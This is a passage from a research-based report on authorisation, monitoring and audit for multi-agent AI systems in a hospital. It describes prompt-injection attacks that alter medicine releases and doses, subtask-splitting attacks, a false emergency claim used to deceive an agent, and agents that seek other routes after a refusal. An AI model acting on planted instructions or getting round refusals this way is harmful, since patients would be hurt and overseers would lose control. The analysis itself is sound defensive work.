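These ratings are judgements. Elsewhere in the same paper, a comparison of standards gives MCP no credit for changing keys or withdrawing authority, and partial credit for the log. The evidence for the frameworks also varies, because Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so the finding means that developers must add one. Many operators of MCP servers have not done so. A survey by Zhou and colleagues, which *Delegation Without Trust* cites, found that over 40% of 7,973 live servers exposed tools without any authentication.

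Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker that meets their requirements in about 160 lines of code. It issues a narrower token at each hand-over, ties the token to the receiving agent, and checks every tool call. To measure how far an attacker could get by taking over a sub-agent, they generated 2,000 random delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 combinations of tool and resource. When agents shared one broad bearer token, the compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions. With the broker, it could perform exactly the actions in its delegated subtask, an average of 1.5. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop.

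The size of the reduction is weak evidence of what would happen in a real hospital, because the researchers chose how large the environment was and how narrow the subtasks were. The more useful result is that adding resources to the environment did not increase the sub-agent's reach. The timings exclude network delay, and the tests did not use a language model. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, although they tested a separate demonstration program.

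If an attacker can present the sub-agent's workload identity, or controls the sub-agent through a planted instruction, the broker cannot stop them from misusing the few actions the task permits.

### Following information from one agent to another

ScopeGate checks each call separately, so it cannot detect whether a request to release medicines began with the doctor or with an outside agent. SEAgent, the defence by Ji and colleagues, keeps a graph of how information has passed between users, agents, tools and databases, with an arrow for each message or tool result. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the paths leading to it against a set of rules.

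The rules rely on labels. An agent or database is either "trusted" or "unfiltered", meaning that nobody has verified it. A tool also has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether it returns personal data. The following rule, with its variables renamed, guards against unverified agents:

```
Goal deny
Path agent:$Sender -> * -> tool:$Target
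Rule Sender.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND Target.sensitivity!="LOW"
```

Suppose the hospital labels the insurer's agent "unfiltered", and that agent's reply about home nursing contains a planted request to release an extra medicine. The coordinating agent forwards the request to the pharmacy agent, which calls its release tool. The graph now has a path from the insurer's agent to the tool, and the star in the rule covers the two agents in between. SEAgent blocks the release because the sender is unfiltered and the tool's sensitivity is not low, so it does not have to detect that the message is an attack. The same rule stops the smart-lock attack.

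The rule would also block a release that the doctor wanted if the coordinating agent had already received the insurer's reply in the same round of work, because the path would look the same. The hospital could relabel the insurer's agent as trusted, but then the rule would no longer stop an instruction planted in that agent's replies. With only two labels, the hospital would need a more specific rule to trust the insurer's agent about coverage but not about medicines.

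No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, the same attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent. Both benchmarks test single agents. For attacks that pass between agents, Ji and colleagues relied on the smart-lock case. Their multi-agent benchmark measured speed and task success without enforcing any rules.

The perfect score also depends on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected. In separate tests on legitimate tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both of which used three or more tools. In each case, an agent had read Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would prevent these false alarms, but it would also remove the protection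 against content that anyone can edit.

If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action, so an unforeseen attack can get through. ScopeGate refuses the action in that case, so a legitimate task will fail if the rules don't cover it. SEAgent can also ask the user about an action. If the user chooses to always allow that pattern of action, the system adds a permanent exception that takes priority over the broader rule, so a single careless answer can permanently allow harmful actions that fit the pattern.

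### When to check

A discharge can take hours, and the doctor's authority may change before it ends. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) compares three times at which a system could check that authority.

Checking only at the start is simple, but the agents would keep working after the doctor cancelled the discharge. Checking at each access would stop them at the next request, but this could leave the work half done, with the medicines ready and the nursing visit unconfirmed, so the system needs a way to clean up. Checking at completion, before the coordinating agent returns its results, can keep them from someone who has lost the right to see them, but it is too late to stop a payment that an agent has already made.

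Tallam favours checking at each access, and Ibrahim and Li require a check for every action. The check has to use current information. If the enforcement point checks only the token's expiry time, an agent that makes $v$ requests per second can make up to $vL$ more requests after the doctor withdraws her authorisation, where $L$ is the token's remaining lifetime in seconds. South also suggests limiting how many times a token can be used. Parakhin, whose analysis Tallam cites, found that this reduced unauthorised operations 120-fold.

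The enforcement point must also refuse requests when it cannot find the information it needs. Tallam describes a fault in a commercial AI platform, which was meant to restrict each session to one workspace. When the platform failed to link a session to its workspace, it used a global login instead. Users remained logged in, but their requests could reach resources outside the intended workspace. No attacker was involved. Engineers fixed the fault by making the request fail whenever the link failed.

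### Combinations of permitted requests

Checking each request separately cannot stop the coordinating agent from telling the insurer about the patient's HIV medicine, because the agent is allowed both to read the medication list and to write to the insurer. Attackers can exploit the same weakness by splitting a legitimate request into harmless-looking subtasks that together break security policy. Tallam cites an attack of this kind that succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

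One remedy is to make the rules depend on what has happened so far. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an agent that has just read untrusted content should lose its write permission until it is reauthorised. *Tether* (2026) enforces rules over the whole sequence of an agent's actions. For the discharge, a rule could block all messages from the coordinating agent to the insurer once the agent has received the full medication list.

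Such rules interact in ways that are hard to foresee, and *Tether* acknowledges that writing realistic ones is tedious and prone to error. It therefore offers a way to prove that a set of rules $\Pi$ never permits a bad outcome:

$$\forall \bar a:\; \neg\,\mathrm{bad}\big(\mathrm{exec}_{\Pi}(S_0, \bar a)\big).$$

The statement to be proved is that no sequence of actions $\bar a$, of any length, leads from the starting state $S_0$ to a bad state while the rules are in force. A language model tries to write the proof, and the proof checker Lean verifies it, so a mistake by the model cannot make a false statement pass. The proof covers only the outcomes that somebody has defined as bad, so the hospital would first have to anticipate the case of the insurer and the medication list.

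Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, track files instead. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted. Their monitor records the origins of every file. If an agent creates file $z'$ from inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the recorded origins $\mathcal{L}$ satisfy

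$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \mathcal{L}(z_1) \cup \cdots \cup \mathcal{L}(z_k).$$

The new file inherits the origins of all its inputs, even those from which the agent copied nothing. The monitor can then trace the attachment back to the raw rows and check this against the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and the strict version blocks the last two.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In 120 malicious runs per model, the monitor reduced the number in which the agent carried out forbidden actions from 52 to 6 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs with the monitor in place. In a separate test, the monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 48 when the researchers removed the links between files.

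This approach needs a complete record of what the agents did. When the researchers withheld part of that record, the monitor detected 51 of the 80 violations. Blocking every unknown case reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%. A hospital would face this problem whenever an agent used a tool that did not report its effects.

Tracking origins can also be too cautious. A one-line confirmation that the patient takes no injected medicines reveals little, but it still counts as derived from the full medication list. Someone has to decide when a summary has removed enough detail to leave the hospital. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved, partly because a neural network combines the information and nobody can specify exactly what its output will reveal. An organisation can still prohibit particular combinations and record the sources behind each result.

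### Asking a person

Some decisions depend on what the doctor meant. The obvious way to settle them is to ask her, but the information she is shown limits how well she can answer. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
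|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface stated, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. It also linked the statement to the supporting events. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from organising them could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the difference ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best interface, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

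For the discharge, a prompt that reads "Send message to insurer?" would be almost useless. The doctor would need to see that the message contains the full medication list, including a medicine unrelated to this stay, and that she asked only for approval of home nursing. The system should take these facts from its own records, because a subverted agent could describe its request misleadingly. It should also tie her approval to the exact message, so the agent cannot change the text afterwards.

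Frequent prompts also create a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the programming assistant approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts may be for safe commands, but Anthropic also tested people on dangerous ones, and Hyrax reports that they caught only 143 of 1,053. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

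Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but gave no useful indication of what it would do to the files.

Standing rules are one way to try to reduce the number of approval prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested them with 113 people who did not work in software. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third set rules in advance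 for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

The third group received fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but blocked the fewest unnecessary actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved 66.8% of the prompts for unnecessary actions, compared with 40.3% in the first group and 46.1% in the second. The groups did not see identical sets of prompts, and Yan assigned some late recruits directly to the third group, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The study still shows that people who write rules do not necessarily use them to make decisions in advance.

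Automated review is the main alternative to asking a person. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test, and its performance did not decline over a session. Anthropic sells the product, but the gap is very large. In an earlier evaluation that Tallam cites, where the user's authority was deliberately ambiguous, Claude Code's permission system missed 81.0% of the cases it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent carried them out by editing files.

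These results are compatible because a reviewer can often recognise a destructive command from its text, but cannot tell from the text whether the user permitted it. An automated reviewer can therefore answer many routine prompts, provided that fixed rules still limit what is allowed, and people can concentrate on a few important decisions. People may also review whole plans better than single steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, and infers that they read plans more carefully than prompts, although plans may also give them more to object to.

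### Valid requests that are still wrong

Enforcement outside the model prevents an agent from exceeding its authority, but it does not ensure that the agent uses that authority as its principal intended. Ji and colleagues showed this with CaMeL, a defence that plans an agent's steps from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later cannot add a step. In their example, a homeowner asked the agent to give the daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a line with a different ID to the message. The agent followed the correct plan, but it took the attacker's ID from the message and gave the attacker access.

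In the equivalent hospital case, a doctor asks the pharmacy agent to draft a prescription at the dose in a cardiologist's letter, and a planted line changes the dose from 5 mg to 10 mg. The right agent uses a permitted tool for the right patient, and 10 mg is a normal dose for many people, so the wrong dose lies within $X$ in the notation above. The hospital could shrink $X$ to the single correct value only if it already knew the dose, and then it would not need the agent to read the letter.

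Checking the value itself can catch some of these errors. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that maintain industrial machines, compares each proposed value with a physical model of the machine. A pharmacy system could similarly compare a dose with the patient's weight and kidney function. This would stop 500 mg, but it might not stop 10 mg. Somebody has to compare the draft with the original letter to catch that error.

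*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. This is useful when the other route avoids sensitive data, but it is a problem when the user objected to the result and the rule blocked only one way of reaching it. For example, a records agent that cannot open a second patient's chart might find the same facts in a shared ward summary that the rules allow it to read.

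Tighter rules reduce these gaps but block more legitimate work. *ConfGuard* reports that CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo. Adding rules does not reliably improve results. In *NOMOS*, agents completed 47.6% of tasks under 10 rules that a model derived from the written policy, and 42.8% under 16 handwritten rules.

A rule that gives the same answer every time can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) makes this point about its own rules and recommends testing them with scenarios from independent authors and with mutation tests, in which engineers deliberately alter a rule to see whether the tests detect the change. A hospital could also run new rules on a month of past discharges before turning them on. Clinicians could then review every request the rules would have refused and identify any that a patient needed.

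## Access rules for patient records, prescribing and emergencies

Permission to open a patient's chart can change during a shift, so a fixed rule can't check it as easily as whether a bank account is on an approved list, which rarely changes. A doctor may read the chart because she is treating the patient, but she loses that reason when a colleague takes over the patient's care. While she is treating the patient, she may open the chart to adjust a dose, but not to look for candidates for a drug trial unless the patient or the hospital's rules also allow that. The patient may also have asked the hospital to keep part of the record from certain people.

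A clinical access rule depends on the patient, the care relationship, the purpose, the patient's consent and the time. An agent's request may contain only the patient's number. The hospital has to look up the rest, and its records may be out of date, for instance when a doctor starts treating a patient whom reception has not yet admitted.

A wrong refusal can also do harm. A bank that wrongly blocks a payment can often make it a day later, but a patient may need an antibiotic now. If a pharmacy agent can't read her allergies, she may have to wait for the antibiotic or may get one she is allergic to.

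### What a SMART scope permits

Many record systems share data through FHIR, a health data standard from the organisation HL7. FHIR divides a record into units called *resources*. A blood pressure reading is an Observation, a hospital stay is an Encounter, and an order for a medicine is a MedicationRequest. SMART on FHIR uses OAuth to control which resources a program can reach.

In HL7's *SMART App Launch*, a scope consists of a level, a resource type and letters for the permitted operations: `c` for create, `r` for read, `u` for update, `d` for delete and `s` for search. The following scopes all permit reading and searching medication orders.

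| Scope | Whose orders it covers | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `patient/MedicationRequest.rs` | One patient's | The patient selected when the program starts |
| `user/MedicationRequest.rs` | Those of every patient the user can see | The user's own permissions |
| `system/MedicationRequest.rs` | Those of every patient the program can see | A policy the hospital has set for that program |

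With the user-level scope, the records agent can read no more than the doctor can, which prevents the simplest kind of confused deputy. But the doctor may have access to hundreds of patients' records. With the system-level scope, the doctor's permissions do not limit what the agent can read.

HL7 says patient-level scopes cover "what and not who". The patient's number comes with the token, in the *launch context*, and the server limits the scope to that patient. The context can also include the current admission, but this only informs the program and does not narrow its access. HL7 also lets a scope include a search filter, such as laboratory results only, so a server could in principle accept a filter for one admission. That filter could be dangerous for a medication list because it might leave out long-term medicines the patient was already taking at home.

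A scope does not identify an agent either. The server issues the token to a registered program. If a hospital registers its whole agent platform as one program, every agent on it can get the same access, possibly including agents that nobody has reviewed. At one health system, approved low-code tools had produced about three agents for every use case the system had formally cleared, according to the Coalition for Health AI, a US industry group (CHAI, 2026).

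SMART's closest equivalent to a task name is an optional `intent` value, such as "reconcile-medications". Apps use it to choose which screen to open, and HL7 does not standardise its values. A server that received only the scope could not determine whether the records agent was requesting the orders for a discharge or for a marketing study.

Scopes can also be broader than the job requires. An app that adds blood pressure readings needs permission to create Observations, which would also let it add a false laboratory result. The scope `patient/*.rs` covers every resource type the server offers now and any it adds later, such as genetic data.

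Even when the scope allows a request, the hospital's own permissions still apply, and neither FHIR nor SMART has a way to describe them. A server may therefore answer a permitted search with a success code and silently leave out some results. If the records agent treats that answer as complete, it may write "no other medicines" in the summary. The software around the agent could prevent this by labelling the list as limited to what this account can see, so that the doctor knows to check.

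### Programs that run without a user

HL7's *Backend Services* covers programs that run in the background with nobody logged in. The hospital registers the program and its public key in advance and decides what the program may access. To get a token, the program sends a short signed statement called an *assertion*.

Under HL7's *Client Authentication*, a program requests a token by sending a signed assertion that contains its registered identifier, the address of the service that issues tokens, an expiry time at most five minutes away and a nonce. The service verifies the signature, rejects any repeated nonce and checks that the requested scope falls within what the hospital approved. It then issues a token that should last no more than five minutes. HL7 Europe's *EU Health Data API* uses the same kind of assertion.

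The assertion proves which program is calling but does not identify a doctor, a patient or a task. It protects only the request for the token, and the token itself is an ordinary bearer token.

One of HL7's examples is a service that monitors the laboratory results of everyone in the hospital and generates alerts. A system-level scope suits this service because it needs to see every inpatient, but is a poor fit for the records agent, which is working on one patient for one doctor. HL7 does not forbid background programs from using patient-level or user-level scopes, but the hospital and the program's operator must agree separately on how to identify the patient or user. The transaction token for patient p-5530 could supply this information. The hospital would need an enforcement point in front of the FHIR server to compare the patient number in the token with the patient in each request.

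### Sending purpose and consent with the request

CHAI's guide, announced in July 2026, proposes that the purpose of use and the limits of the patient's consent accompany the data through every tool call and hand-over. If a patient agreed to share her record only for treatment, an analytics agent that received it would have to refuse to analyse it. The guide makes the agent responsible for refusing, but a check outside the model would be more dependable. That check needs consent in a form that software can evaluate. HL7's FAST project has written a guide to this, described in HL7's *The Standard* (2026).

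The Argonaut Project's *SMART Permission Tickets* (2026), a draft intended for HL7, puts some of these facts in a signed ticket. A trusted issuer verifies them and signs. The ticket identifies the patient, the type of request and, if somebody other than the patient is asking, that person or organisation. It also sets limits on what the recipient may release, such as a range of dates. A program presents the ticket to a *data holder*, such as a hospital, which grants the access that five sets have in common:

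$$A = A_{\text{requested}} \cap A_{\text{ticket}} \cap A_{\text{program}} \cap A_{\text{type}} \cap A_{\text{holder}}.$$

A program can get only the access that it requests, that it is eligible to receive, that the ticket and the rules for that type of ticket allow, and that the data holder's policy and systems permit. A ticket can therefore never force a hospital to release something.

Data holders must reject a ticket if it contains a limit they don't recognise, because ignoring a limit would release too much data. They may ignore an unfamiliar fact about the request, since the draft uses facts only to help justify access. Agent developers could use the same distinction to decide which parts of a request another agent may safely skip.

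The Argonaut Project's *Use Case Catalog* describes a woman who wants her elderly mother's records. The ticket specifies the daughter's authority, such as a power of attorney, and omits the family relationship because hospitals' rules for such requests depend on authority. The ticket must expire no later than that authority. It can name the daughter as the requester while a key ties it to the app she uses, so the person with authority is identified separately from the software.

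That separation would also help with agents, but the draft does not distinguish programs that people operate from autonomous ones. Each data holder or network decides whether to admit an AI agent. The Argonaut Project's *Quickstart* has ticket types for patients, people they have authorised, and insurers, but none covers an agent working for a doctor inside her own hospital.

HL7's AI-specific guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, shows how to label data that an AI system produced or changed, so that a later reader can judge whether to rely on it. It does not cover whether the system had permission. Health Samurai's notes from an August meeting, *Agents on FHIR* (2026), describe the guide's scope in a heading as "transparency without judgment". *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a US government page, describes identity, authorisation and delegation for agents as still evolving.

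### Reading, drafting, ordering and prescribing

The hospital should require more confirmation for actions that affect a patient's treatment more directly, because reading the wrong chart exposes private information, but writing the wrong order can injure the patient. The table shows one reasonable way to set these requirements for the discharge.

| Act | What the agent may do alone | What a person must do |
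|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read the records the task covers, for this patient | Approve access to anything else |
| Drafting | Save a draft marked as the agent's work | Check and sign it before it enters the record |
| Ordering a test | Propose the test and give the reason | Sign the order |
| Prescribing | Prepare the medicine and dose, and check for interactions | Compare the draft with its source and sign |
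| Releasing records to an insurer | Gather the answers to the insurer's questions | Approve the exact contents |

This agrees with most of the published advice. The US government page gives the example of an agent that proposes an order for a person to sign, much like Goh and colleagues' discharge assistant. CHAI recommends that an authenticated person vouch for an agent's output before it enters the health record, with the agent's additions and changes clearly marked. These are recommendations, and none measures how many errors people catch when they sign.

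Requiring a signature for every routine act would quickly cause approval fatigue. For some tests, a hospital can set a rule in advance. If clinicians agree that everyone on a certain diuretic needs a potassium test after three days, ordinary software can place the order without using a model. CHAI similarly advises that fixed, validated procedures suit many workflows better than agents.

Releases to insurers need particular care because the insurer's questions determine what the agent looks for. An HL7 newsletter describes agents that handle the whole insurer approval process through three FHIR interfaces, which cover the insurer's requirements, the supporting documents and the request. An agent assigned to get the home nursing approved may send too much because an extra page can help the request and rarely hurts it. The hospital can counter this by accepting only the fields the insurer's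 form requires and blocking attachments unless a person adds them.

The Argonaut draft has a ticket for insurers deciding on a claim, and it ties the release to that claim. The hospital would need something similar for advance approval, when no claim exists yet.

### A design for surgical care

*An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring* (Pylarinou, Gortzis and colleagues, 2026) assigns permissions tool by tool. Its six agents follow heart and lung patients from before surgery until after they go home. Each tool has a scope of read, write or escalate, and an autonomy level that determines whether an agent may use it alone, needs a clinician's approval in some circumstances, or always needs a person.

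Each agent also has a fixed list of tools and can't call any others, whatever its model outputs. A safety filter compares each call with the agent's limits before the call runs, and logs attempts to exceed them. For example, the agent that assesses risk before surgery may read all of a patient's FHIR resources and write a risk report, but may not change the surgical plan. Its stated limits cover tools and actions, but not the care relationship or the purpose.

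For some actions, an agent must involve a clinician when it rates its own confidence below 0.75. If it gives no rating, the software treats its confidence as zero. Self-rated confidence is a weak basis for permission because models tend to be overconfident, as Pylarinou and colleagues acknowledge, and an attacker could plant an instruction to report 0.99. Their paper therefore lists actions that need a clinician's signature however confident the agent is.

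The list of actions that need a signature includes writing an observation to the record, but elsewhere Pylarinou and colleagues let an agent log a routine observation for a stable patient without confirmation. The monitoring agent runs every five to ten minutes, so if each run needed a signature, staff would have to sign between 144 and 288 times a day for each patient. A better rule would let the agent record measurements without a signature but require one for its recommendations.

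Pylarinou and colleagues describe the design as a proposal, and nobody has tested it in practice. They worked through their scenarios on paper without running them in software. They plan to replay data from 94 patients before a clinical pilot.

### When a check fails in an emergency

Suppose the discharged patient falls at home two nights later, and an ambulance brings her back unconscious. A scan shows bleeding in her brain. The emergency doctor needs to know whether she takes an anticoagulant, a medicine that reduces clotting, and which one, because each has its own reversal treatment. He asks the department's agent, which requests her medication list from the records agent. Reception has not admitted her yet, so the hospital has no record that this doctor is treating her, and the enforcement point refuses the request.

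The case for releasing the list is that the check failed because of late paperwork, and nothing suggested misuse. Every minute of delay may worsen the bleeding. The release would let one doctor see one patient's medicines, which he will be entitled to see once reception completes the paperwork.

One reason to refuse access is that anyone can easily claim an emergency, as a researcher did to deceive the agent Ash. If a failed check opened charts automatically, an attacker could also get in by making the check fail, perhaps by overloading the system that stores care relationships.

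Refusing a request for records can protect the patient. If staff identified her from a card in her bag, a search by name might find two women, and using the wrong woman's medication list could lead to the wrong treatment. The Argonaut draft requires data holders to refuse a request if they find no match or more than one. This rule should also apply in an emergency, because using someone else's medication list is worse than having no list.

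The doctor's request differs from an attacker's in how likely it is to be genuine and in what a mistake would cost. Let $q$ be the probability that a request is genuine, $h$ the harm of refusing a genuine one and $d$ the harm of allowing a false one. Allowing the request does less expected harm if $qh > (1-q)d$, or

$$q > \frac{d}{d+h}.$$

If a wrong refusal would be 20 times as harmful as a wrong disclosure, the hospital should allow the request when the chance that it is genuine exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A request to show one doctor one medication list might meet that standard. A request to export every chart on the ward would not, because a wrong disclosure would do far more harm. An agent's request to release a medicine would not meet it either.

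Pylarinou and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to decide when an agent should call a clinician. They initially treat a missed call as three times as harmful as an unnecessary one, so the agent should call whenever the chance that it needs help exceeds 25%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but a hospital that writes down its ratios can at least debate them before an emergency.

### Who may invoke emergency access

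*Emergency access*, also called break-glass, is a deliberate, recorded override of the normal access rules so that a patient can be treated. HL7's profile for background programs does not provide for it, and none of the Argonaut ticket types is for emergencies. A hospital therefore has to build it into its own policies.

An agent should be able to request emergency access but not to invoke it. Its claim that there is an emergency is weak evidence, because the claim may come from something the agent has read, and it would become weaker once attackers learned that it worked. The emergency doctor can see the patient, so his confirmation, after he logs in with his own credentials, raises $q$ far more than anything the agent could write. Pylarinou and colleagues similarly allow an agent that reaches the limit of its authority to ask a clinician to expand that authority for the situation at hand.

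The confirmation has to be quick. The screen should show the patient's name and date of birth, the check that failed and the records the agent will open. It should also let the doctor open the medication list directly, in case the agent isn't working. An agent that is refused access should report the refusal at once, since retrying silently for three minutes delays the doctor as much as a locked chart would.

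The override should replace only the check that failed. Here, the doctor's confirmation replaces the missing care relationship, but the records agent must still prove its identity. It may read only this patient's medicines and allergies and may not write anything, and no agent may pass the access on to the insurer. A broader fallback would repeat the global-login fault that Tallam describes.

Emergency access would sensibly last five minutes at first, the maximum that HL7 recommends for a background program's token. The doctor could renew it while treating the patient, and it should end when reception admits her and his normal access begins. Within a day or two, someone outside the department should review each use to establish that the patient was there, that this doctor treated her, and that the agent opened nothing beyond what he confirmed. If doctors override the same check 40 times a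 week, the hospital should fix its admissions process instead of questioning each doctor.

An agent that notices an emergency before any person does needs no extra access to raise an alarm. In the surgical design, if a patient's mean arterial pressure stays below 65 mmHg for more than 30 seconds during an operation, simple rules alert the theatre team in less than a tenth of a second. The language model, which needs an estimated 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, adds its analysis afterwards. The alert is fast even though the rules can only warn people and have no power over treatment. When the whole hospital is overwhelmed, the design suspends all coordination by agents.

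The doctor should remain responsible for treatment orders even in an emergency. The agent can prepare the order for the reversal drug while the doctor reads the list, but he signs it. If the ordering system is down, staff can follow the hospital's procedure for working without it.

### Protected records and what a summary reveals

Hospitals often apply stricter rules to records about mental health, substance use or HIV. *Proposal 005* (Mandel, 2026), an experimental addition to the Argonaut tickets, expresses such rules in a form that software can apply. A ticket can list categories that the data holder must withhold and categories that the patient has authorised it to release. The data holder withholds any record that falls under both, or that might belong to a withheld category, and rejects the whole ticket if it can't enforce a rule.

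Withholding sensitive data protects privacy but can make treatment unsafe. In one of Mandel's examples, a program that compares medication lists requests that all sensitive data be left out. Suppose the patient takes lithium for bipolar disorder, and her hospital classifies it as mental health information. The pharmacy agent would get a list without lithium and might draft a prescription for ibuprofen, which can raise lithium to toxic levels. The data holder does not have to disclose that it left anything out, because a notice such as "some mental health data withheld" would reveal that the patient has mental health records. Mandel leaves open how the data holder should respond in such cases.

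One solution is to run the interaction check where the full list is stored. The pharmacy agent submits ibuprofen, and a protected service replies that a pharmacist needs to review the prescription. The reply does not mention lithium, and several other conditions could have caused the same reply. But an agent that submitted 50 medicines could work out the hidden medicine from the pattern of replies. The service should therefore limit the number of queries and send the details only to the pharmacist.

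Summaries can leak in much the same way. If the records agent removes the diagnosis of bipolar disorder but writes "check lithium level in one week", most clinicians will infer the diagnosis, as they would from an appointment at a psychiatric clinic. Mandel lets data holders classify records by labels, departments or types of note, but a summary is new text and has none of these unless the software carries them over.

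It is safer to filter the patient's records before the records agent reads them. If the agent reads the full chart and then tries to leave out what the insurer may not see, her privacy depends on the model's judgement of what a reader could infer. The agent can't repeat a protected note it has never seen, but the filter must also catch the lithium order and the clinic appointment, since a reader could infer protected information from them. The hospital would need two summaries, one from the full record for the clinicians treating her and one from the filtered record for the insurer. Producing them in separate runs with separate memories would keep the first from influencing the second.

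The insurer's summary should carry a notice that it may be incomplete. If the hospital puts the same notice on every summary it sends, readers can't infer anything about this patient from it, but they may soon start to ignore it.

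## What the audit log records, and how it can be wrong

The colleague who reviews an emergency override the next day was not in the department when it happened, so she must rely on the audit log alone to establish that the agent opened nothing beyond what the doctor confirmed. A single request can leave entries in several logs, and she may be unable to identify who initiated it, even if every entry is accurate.

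### One request in four logs

Suppose the coordinating agent asks the records agent for the medication list of patient p-5530. A *relay*, a program that delivers messages between agents, passes the request on. The records agent calls a tool, which queries the record system. If nobody planned the four logs together, they might contain entries like these, which are made up for illustration.

| Log | Entry | What the reviewer still doesn't know |
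|---|---|---|
| Relay | 14:05:01, `coordinating-agent` to `records-agent`, delivered | What the records agent did next |
| Records agent | 14:05:02, fetching medicines for discharge | Whether a doctor asked for this |
| Tool server | 14:05:03, `get_medicines`, p-5530, success | Which agent made the call |
| Record system | 14:05:03, `svc-records` read medicines, p-5530 | Which agent, doctor and task were behind the read |

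None of the entries names the doctor. The reviewer could try to match the entries by time, but this fails when two agents ask about the same patient in the same second, or when one system's clock runs a few seconds fast.

The record system knows the caller only as `svc-records`, a service account that may serve many agents. This is common; Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a constructed example of the trouble this causes. A firm's agent emails documents and keeps a signed log. That log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. From the two logs alone, an auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth email without logging it, the agent's log lost the entry, or a person used the account.

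Separate identities don't help much if nothing connects one agent's entries to another's. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), agent A gives a task to agent B, which calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call but doesn't show that A started the task. *SARC* (2026) warns that a coordinating agent's log can lose the same information by summarising. If the log keeps only "the agent decided X", nobody can tell later whether that agent made the decision or another agent did so on its behalf. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

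*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing connections matter. In simulated tasks in health care, finance and three other fields, one agent caused harm through ordinary protocol operations, for instance by claiming an approval it had no power to give. A language model then read the logs and tried to name the agent responsible. Its average F1 score was 29.7% with only the records that the protocols' own software keeps. The score rose to 95.5% when records of the same runs included links between the choice of an agent, the message that reached it, how that agent used the message and the resulting change.

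For A2A alone, the score rose from 20.0% to 100%. A2A's own records cover agent cards, messages and changes in a task's state, but they don't show how a client chose an agent or which agent first relied on a message. A protocol that sends everything through a central coordinator scored 69.0% with its own records. A2A's 100% is probably too high, because the same team designed the attacks and the extra records. But A2A's two scores come from the same runs, so the extra records account for most of the difference.

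### The Connexin study

Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026) built Connexin for clinical research in which one agent might define a group of patients, another check dosing rules and a third review the result. When they tested the system in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, its log contained false names, so better links would not have helped.

Connexin runs each agent on its own network and in its own container, an isolated environment with limited rights. All messages go through a relay, which checks each one against a list of the recipients and message types that the sender may use. The relay puts permitted messages in the recipient's mailbox and writes every decision to a ledger. Agents check their mailboxes twice a second and acknowledge each message they have processed. A gateway brings in work from outside. Before the study, Connexin passed its own verification suite, which tested connectivity,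 isolation, policy and the ledger.

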